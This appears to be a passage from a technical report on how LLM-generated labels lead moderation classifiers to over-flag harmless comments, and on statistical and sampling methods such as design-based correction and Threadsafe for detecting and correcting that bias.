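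In principle, the causes should produce different patterns of removals. If the rule is too strict, a careful reviewer who applies it will uphold the removal. Removals caused by a software fault should start suddenly and stop when the fault is repaired. Errors learned from LLM labels should begin when a retrained classifier goes into use and cluster in the kinds of posts that the LLM mislabels.

To test whether the LLM's labels caused wrongful removals, a platform could train two otherwise identical classifiers, one on those labels and one on good human labels for the same posts, and run both on the posts it had wrongly removed. If only the classifier trained on the LLM's labels flagged them, those labels would be the likely cause. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the training data and usually don't have the removed posts.

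## Ways to detect and correct over-labelling

A platform that labels its own training data can catch much of the over-labelling before a classifier learns it. Nearly all the remedies need some human labels, and most of the difficulty is in choosing which comments people should label.

### Comparing prompts

The usual first step is to test a prompt on comments that people have already labelled. Pangakis and Wolken used 250 texts per task and consider this check always necessary because GPT-4's performance varied so much between tasks.

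A sample of 250 comments is enough to reject a labeller as bad as Falcon, but too small to find a narrower bias. If toxic comments were as common as they are in the news comments, a random sample of 250 would include about 19 toxic comments and 231 harmless ones. For an LLM with Haiku's error rates, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points for the false-positive rate and about 21 percentage points for recall. Only about 14 of the harmless comments would contain four or more second-person words.

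A team concerned about those comments should sample them deliberately. About 400 harmless ones would reduce that group's margin of error to 5 percentage points, while a random sample would need more than 7,000 comments to contain as many.

To compare two labelling prompts, people need to label only the comments on which the prompts disagree, because the other comments affect both prompts' scores equally. If the prompts disagree on 5% of 10,000 comments, labelling a random 200 of those 500 would probably show which prompt is right more often. It wouldn't reveal the mistakes that both prompts make.

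Prompts need testing because sensible changes can backfire. Yue told Haiku that addressing someone is not by itself toxic, which should have reduced the bias against "you". Instead, the gap between Haiku's and the raters' trends with reply depth grew from 1.24 to about 1.50 percentage points per level of reply. When Haiku reasoned at length before answering, the gap grew to 2.07.

Automatic prompt-writing did not raise average accuracy when Casanova and colleagues tested DSPy, a program that selects the examples to put in a prompt. Accuracy averaged 80.2% with DSPy and 80.3% with a prompt that only named the category, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.7% to 72.3%. Longer prompts corrected only 34.8% of errors in the same experiments, so a team with a poor labeller may get better results by changing the model.

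### Checking that the model's concept fits the rule

Before anyone labels a comment, a team can shortlist models by comparing each model's own description of toxicity with the platform's rule. Casanova and colleagues made this comparison using their datasets' definitions. Models with closer matches tended to be more accurate, and the correlation was stronger when the labelling prompt included four examples (0.62, compared with 0.41 for the bare prompt). Even a correlation of 0.62 leaves most of the variation in accuracy unexplained, so the method can't replace human labels.

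Casanova and colleagues also recommend testing several reasonable wordings of the definition and reporting how much the labels change. If the LLM flags 8% of comments under one wording and 20% under another that the moderators consider equivalent, the labels depend heavily on a choice the team had thought unimportant.

Splitting the rule into separate questions can help too. In the TikTok experiment, this moved GPT-5.2's share of hostile labels closer to people's on 17 of 22 topics. Splitting can also show which part of a rule is unclear. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, crowd workers agreed more on whether a comment referred to immigrants than on whether it portrayed them negatively. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.57 to 0.59 for the first question and 0.43 to 0.49 for the second. Clearer guidance on "negatively" would therefore probably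 help more than a longer list of who counts as an immigrant. Splitting the rule did not fix the labels for comments about border control.

### Why overall agreement is not enough

Teams often choose the prompt or model with the highest Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of comments on which the LLM and the human reference agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each flagged its actual number of comments at random. For Haiku, pₒ is 0.799 and pₑ is 0.223 × 0.076 + 0.777 × 0.924 = 0.735, so κ is about 0.24. A labeller that called every comment harmless would agree with the human reference on 92.4% of comments, but its κ would be zero.

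Kappa is therefore better than plain accuracy when few comments are toxic. But it is calculated only from the numbers of toxic and harmless comments that were flagged and not flagged, so it doesn't depend on which comments were mislabelled. Haiku wrongly flagged 174 of the 924 harmless comments in a set of 1,000. About 55 of the 924 contain four or more second-person words, and Haiku flagged about half of those. Kappa would have been the same if the 174 errors had included all 55 of these comments or none of them.

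Yue proves a general version of this for any trend that is a weighted sum of labels, such as the change in toxicity per level of reply. A flag on a deep reply raises the trend and a flag on an opening comment lowers it, so moving a false alarm from a harmless opening comment to a harmless deep reply raises the trend without changing any of the four counts. The trend is highest when the flags within each class, toxic and harmless, are on the deepest comments, and lowest when they are on the shallowest. Moving the flags one at a time gives almost every value in between.

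On the news comments, if a labeller flagged as many comments as the raters and had a κ of 0.9, the measured change could be anywhere from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. At a κ of 0.5, the range is −3.02 to +7.12. The LLMs' κ was at most 0.33, compared with 0.43 for a single crowd rater.

Real labellers do better than the worst case in these ranges. On six of the seven sets of comments that Yue tested, labellers with a higher κ tended to distort the depth trend less. But when all seven LLMs flagged as many news comments as the raters did, the two with the highest κ distorted the trend most. A low κ is therefore a good reason to reject a labeller, but small differences in κ are little help in choosing between decent ones. Checking agreement separately at each reply depth would expose this error, and a team can check topics or kinds of comment the same way.

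### Combining labels

Having several models vote removes the errors they don't share. Suppose three labellers each have Haiku's false-positive rates and make mistakes independently within each group of comments. A majority vote would reduce the share of harmless comments flagged from 12% to 4% among those without a second-person word. Among those with four or more, the share would barely change from 51%, because a vote can't help when each labeller is wrong about half the time. If each labeller wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless comments in a group, the vote would flag 65% of them.

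Real models also share mistakes, as all seven LLMs did with "you". Labels produced by giving the same model several prompts would probably share even more.

Adding LLM labels to human ones can also make a classifier worse. Cheng and colleagues collected labels for chatbot responses from three people and three LLMs (GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2). When the labels were combined in standard ways, classifiers trained on all six sets did much worse than those trained only on the three human sets.

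### A separate class for disputed content

An LLM can sort comments into more than two classes. Some guard models, which screen messages to and from chatbots, use three. The model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels each message safe, unsafe or controversial. A strict setting treats controversial messages as unsafe and a loose setting treats them as safe, so a children's forum and a political debating site could use the same labels.

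*OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a rival system, objects that this forces users to accept or reject all controversial content together. A site can't use the switch to be strict about sexual content and lenient about politics. OpenGuardrails instead lets users choose which categories to check for each request and set a sensitivity threshold between 0 and 1. This is more flexible, but if a harmless message scores above a harmful one, a threshold still can't clear the first without also clearing the second.

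A third class for disputed comments in the training set lets the team send them to human reviewers instead of training the student model to treat them as toxic. The team could also leave these comments out, but the student would then not be trained on borderline cases. Neither option helps when the LLM confidently labels a harmless comment toxic. Storing the LLM's probability or 0–100 rating has similar benefits, and the team can move the cut-off later without paying to relabel everything.

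### Which comments people should label

If people checked only the comments that the LLM is unsure about, they would miss its confident mistakes. They should also check comments where a mistake would matter a lot, such as those that the software would remove without review, and some comments chosen at random. *Threadsafe*, Yue's method for choosing comments to label, reserves at least a tenth of each main round of human labels for randomly chosen comments, so that the model's overconfidence doesn't keep people from finding its mistakes.

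Experts cost more than crowd workers, so it makes sense to use them where the crowd is divided. In the TikTok study, the expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of comments overall and 96% of those the workers had labelled unanimously. The expert also agreed with individual workers (average κ of 0.65) more than the workers agreed with each other (0.47).

### Correcting for known error rates in training

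If a team knows how often the LLM is wrong, it can adjust the student. Let q be the student's estimate of the chance that the LLM would label a comment toxic, a the LLM's false-positive rate and b its false-negative rate. Rearranging the formula for random errors gives the chance that people would call the comment toxic:

h = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

Haiku's error rates vary with the kind of comment, so the team needs separate rates for each kind. Suppose Haiku catches 80% of the toxic comments that have four or more second-person words and 60% of those that have none. Yue measured false-positive rates of 51% for the first group and 12% for the second, so the right thresholds would be 0.66 and 0.36, respectively. A single threshold of 0.42, which would be right if the error rates didn't vary, would flag clearly harmless comments in the first group, because they score about 0.51.

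This correction works only for groups that someone has thought to measure. It also magnifies the student's other errors, because it divides by 1 − a − b, which is only 0.29 for comments with many second-person words. An error of 0.05 in q becomes an error of 0.17 in h.

### Learning from soft labels

A soft label is a mixture, such as 70% toxic and 30% harmless. The simplest version is the share of labellers who called the text toxic. In a more complex version, Cheng and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how much to trust each labeller on each text.

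The method alternates between two steps. One trains the classifier on the current soft labels. The other tests the classifier on 1,000 texts with reliable labels, grouped by topic and correct label, and adjusts the weight given to the labellers to improve results for the group where the classifier does worst. The table shows the results for chatbot responses, with about 28,000 in the training set and 2,000 in the test set.

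| Labels used for training | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of six labellers | 79.2% | 59.6% |
| Share of votes | 85.5% | 62.6% |
| Only the 1,000 reliable labels | 85.0% | 67.1% |
| Learned trust in each labeller | 89.8% | 77.8% |

Worst-group accuracy is useful for detecting over-labelling because some groups contain only harmless responses on one topic. In such a group, an accuracy of 59.6% means a false-positive rate of 40.4%. But the worst group could instead be a toxic one, and then the improvement would be in recall.

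The method assumes that each text gets at least one correct label. If every labeller calls a harmless comment toxic, no weighting of their labels can produce "harmless". Including some human labellers therefore makes sense, especially for kinds of comment that LLMs tend to over-flag. The method takes about twice as much computation as the simpler ones.

### Small sets of reliable labels

In the third row of the table, a classifier trained on 1,000 reliable labels beat one trained on the majority votes for about 28,000 responses. Part of its advantage in the worst group came from a training method that focuses on that group, but it still won (67.1% to 62.3%) when the majority-vote classifier used the same method. The small set did worse on the harder task of sorting questions into 15 categories, with an average accuracy of 65.3%, compared with 73.8% for majority voting on about 7,000 questions.

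Google Research (2025) announced a much larger saving in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A reduction of that size would replace a million labels with a hundred. That could make expert labels affordable, but the choice of comments to label would then matter a great deal, because a hundred random news comments would include only five or six harmless ones with four or more second-person words.

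The saving was smaller in the TikTok experiment. With 530 human labels, mostly for comments that the student had classified with low confidence, the students scored a macro-F1 of 0.703 to 0.714, which is 0.02 to 0.03 lower than with all 3,800 human labels. The labels cost $44 instead of $316. However, all four types of student did better with the full set of GPT-5.2's labels, which cost even less. For a rule that the LLM applies well, a few hundred human labels may be more useful for testing than for training.

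### Testing the finished classifier

The team should set the student's threshold using human-labelled posts from the stream the student will screen, so that the base rate is right. It shouldn't use the comments it chose the prompt with, because the prompt may suit those comments unusually well.

A random sample of 400 comments above the removal threshold would show the student's precision to within about 5 percentage points. To find out which harmless comments it removes, the team also needs false-positive rates by topic, by dialect and by whether the comment addresses someone. Each group needs a large enough sample, because even if the student flags none of 300 harmless comments on a topic, its true false-positive rate there could still be as high as 1%.

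False-positive rates don't have to be equal in every group. Even a single crowd rater flagged harmless comments somewhat more often when they contained many second-person words. The difference suggests a problem when it is much larger for the student classifier than for a person.

People who label comments for a test of dialect bias should know which dialect they are reading, as in the experiment by Sap and colleagues. Otherwise, their labels could hide the moderation classifier's bias.

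The team can test for bias without human labels by repeating the pronoun swap on a few thousand comments and counting how many of the student's decisions change. Yue compared Haiku, Sonnet and seven older classifiers, each at two thresholds. Labellers whose flag rate rose more when a "you" was added to a comment also tended to show a larger rise in false positives with reply depth (a rank correlation of 0.74). The same approach should work for names of groups or political parties, but it can find only the biases that someone thinks to test.

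When a test reveals over-labelling of a certain kind of comment, people can relabel comments of that kind and the team can retrain the classifier on the new labels. Successful appeals can supply more cases.

### Correcting a total or a trend

A platform may also want to know how many toxic comments it has, or whether toxicity is rising. The standard correction for a trend divides it by recall minus the false-positive rate, because random errors shrink a trend by that factor. For Haiku, this changes a rise of 0.93 points per level of reply to a rise of 2.02, which is even further from the fall of 0.12 in the raters' labels.

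If Haiku's errors had all been random, they would have shrunk the fall that the raters found from 0.12 to about 0.06. The rest of Haiku's trend, about +0.99, comes from errors that vary with reply depth. Dividing Haiku's trend by 0.46 restores the fall of 0.12 but more than doubles the part caused by these errors.

Yue tested this correction on 441 combinations of labeller, dataset and trend. In 56% of them, the correction moved the result further from the raters' result.

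Design-based correction avoids this by measuring the errors directly, on comments that each had a known chance of selection. For a million comments labelled by an LLM with Haiku's error rates, it would work like this:

1. The LLM labels all the comments and flags 223,000.
2. The team draws 2,000 comments at random, so each has a 1 in 500 chance of selection, and people label them.
3. The team subtracts the LLM's label from the human label for each sampled comment, with toxic as 1 and harmless as 0. About 348 false alarms count −1 each and 54 missed toxic comments count +1 each, for a total of −294.
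4. Each sampled comment stands for 500, so the correction is −147,000 and the corrected total is 76,000.

In general, if mᵢ is the LLM's label for comment i, zᵢ the human label and πᵢ the chance of selection, then

estimated total = Σ mᵢ + Σ (zᵢ − mᵢ) / πᵢ

The first sum covers all the comments, and the second covers only the sampled ones. A comment with a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts 500 times when it is drawn, so on average it counts once. The estimate is therefore right on average, no matter how biased the LLM is. Comments that users reported or appealed can't replace the sample, because nobody knows how likely each comment was to be reported or appealed.

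The estimate is right on average but imprecise. Its margin of error in this example is about 18,600, compared with 11,600 if the team ignored the LLM and used only the 2,000 human labels. Haiku over-flags so much that taking its labels at face value makes the estimate less precise.

### Three ways to make the correction more precise

*PPI++*, a version of prediction-powered inference, reduces the weight on the LLM's labels when they are poor. In the example, the best weight is about 0.19, which gives a margin of about 11,100, slightly better than the margin from human labels alone.

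Design-based supervised learning (DSL) fits a model that predicts the human label from the LLM's label and other information, then corrects that model's predictions.

*Threadsafe* also changes which comments people label. Some comments affect a trend much more than others, such as very deep replies. People first label a pilot sample that uses a tenth of the budget. A model then learns to predict the human labels from the LLM's scores, the scores of older classifiers and each comment's place in the conversation. Over four more rounds, people label further comments and the model learns from them. Apart from the random share, a comment's chance of selection is proportional to

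|wᵢ| × √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

where wᵢ is the comment's weight in the trend and pᵢ is the model's estimate of the chance that it is toxic. People therefore mostly label comments that matter to the result and that the model is unsure about. At the end, the method corrects the model's predictions in the same way as in the example.

Yue tested these methods in simulations where the human-labelled answer was known. The table shows how often the methods' 95% intervals contained that answer with 250 human labels; the target is 95% of the time. The last column compares interval widths for trends with 1,000 to 8,000 labels.

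| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any test | Threadsafe's interval width as a share of this method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 94.9% | 92% | – |
| DSL | 93.1% | 79% | 75% |
| PPI++ | 89.1% | 55% | 63% |
| Human labels only | 90.3% | 59% | 51% |

The comparison somewhat favours Threadsafe. The other three methods used uniform random samples, although DSL also works with unequal chances of selection. The simulations also reused the collections of comments that Yue had used in choosing Threadsafe's settings. Still, the results suggest that choosing the right comments for people to label can matter as much as the correction.

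A simpler approach did far worse. It used human labels to convert the LLM's scores into probabilities and added these up with no further correction. Its intervals contained the correct value in 21% of tests with 250 labels and 5% with 8,000, because more labels narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

On the news comments, Threadsafe's typical margin for the depth trend was 0.54 points per level with 1,000 labels, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's rise. With 8,000 labels it was 0.16, still too wide to distinguish the raters' slight fall from no change.

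All three methods correct a statistic but do not by themselves repair a trained classifier. The correction in the example lowers the total by 147,000, but the team knows which flags were wrong only for the 2,000 comments that people labelled, so a student trained on the LLM's labels would still learn from all the other mistakes. The platform can apply the same method to the student's removals to estimate how many harmless posts the student takes down each month and whether retraining has reduced that number.
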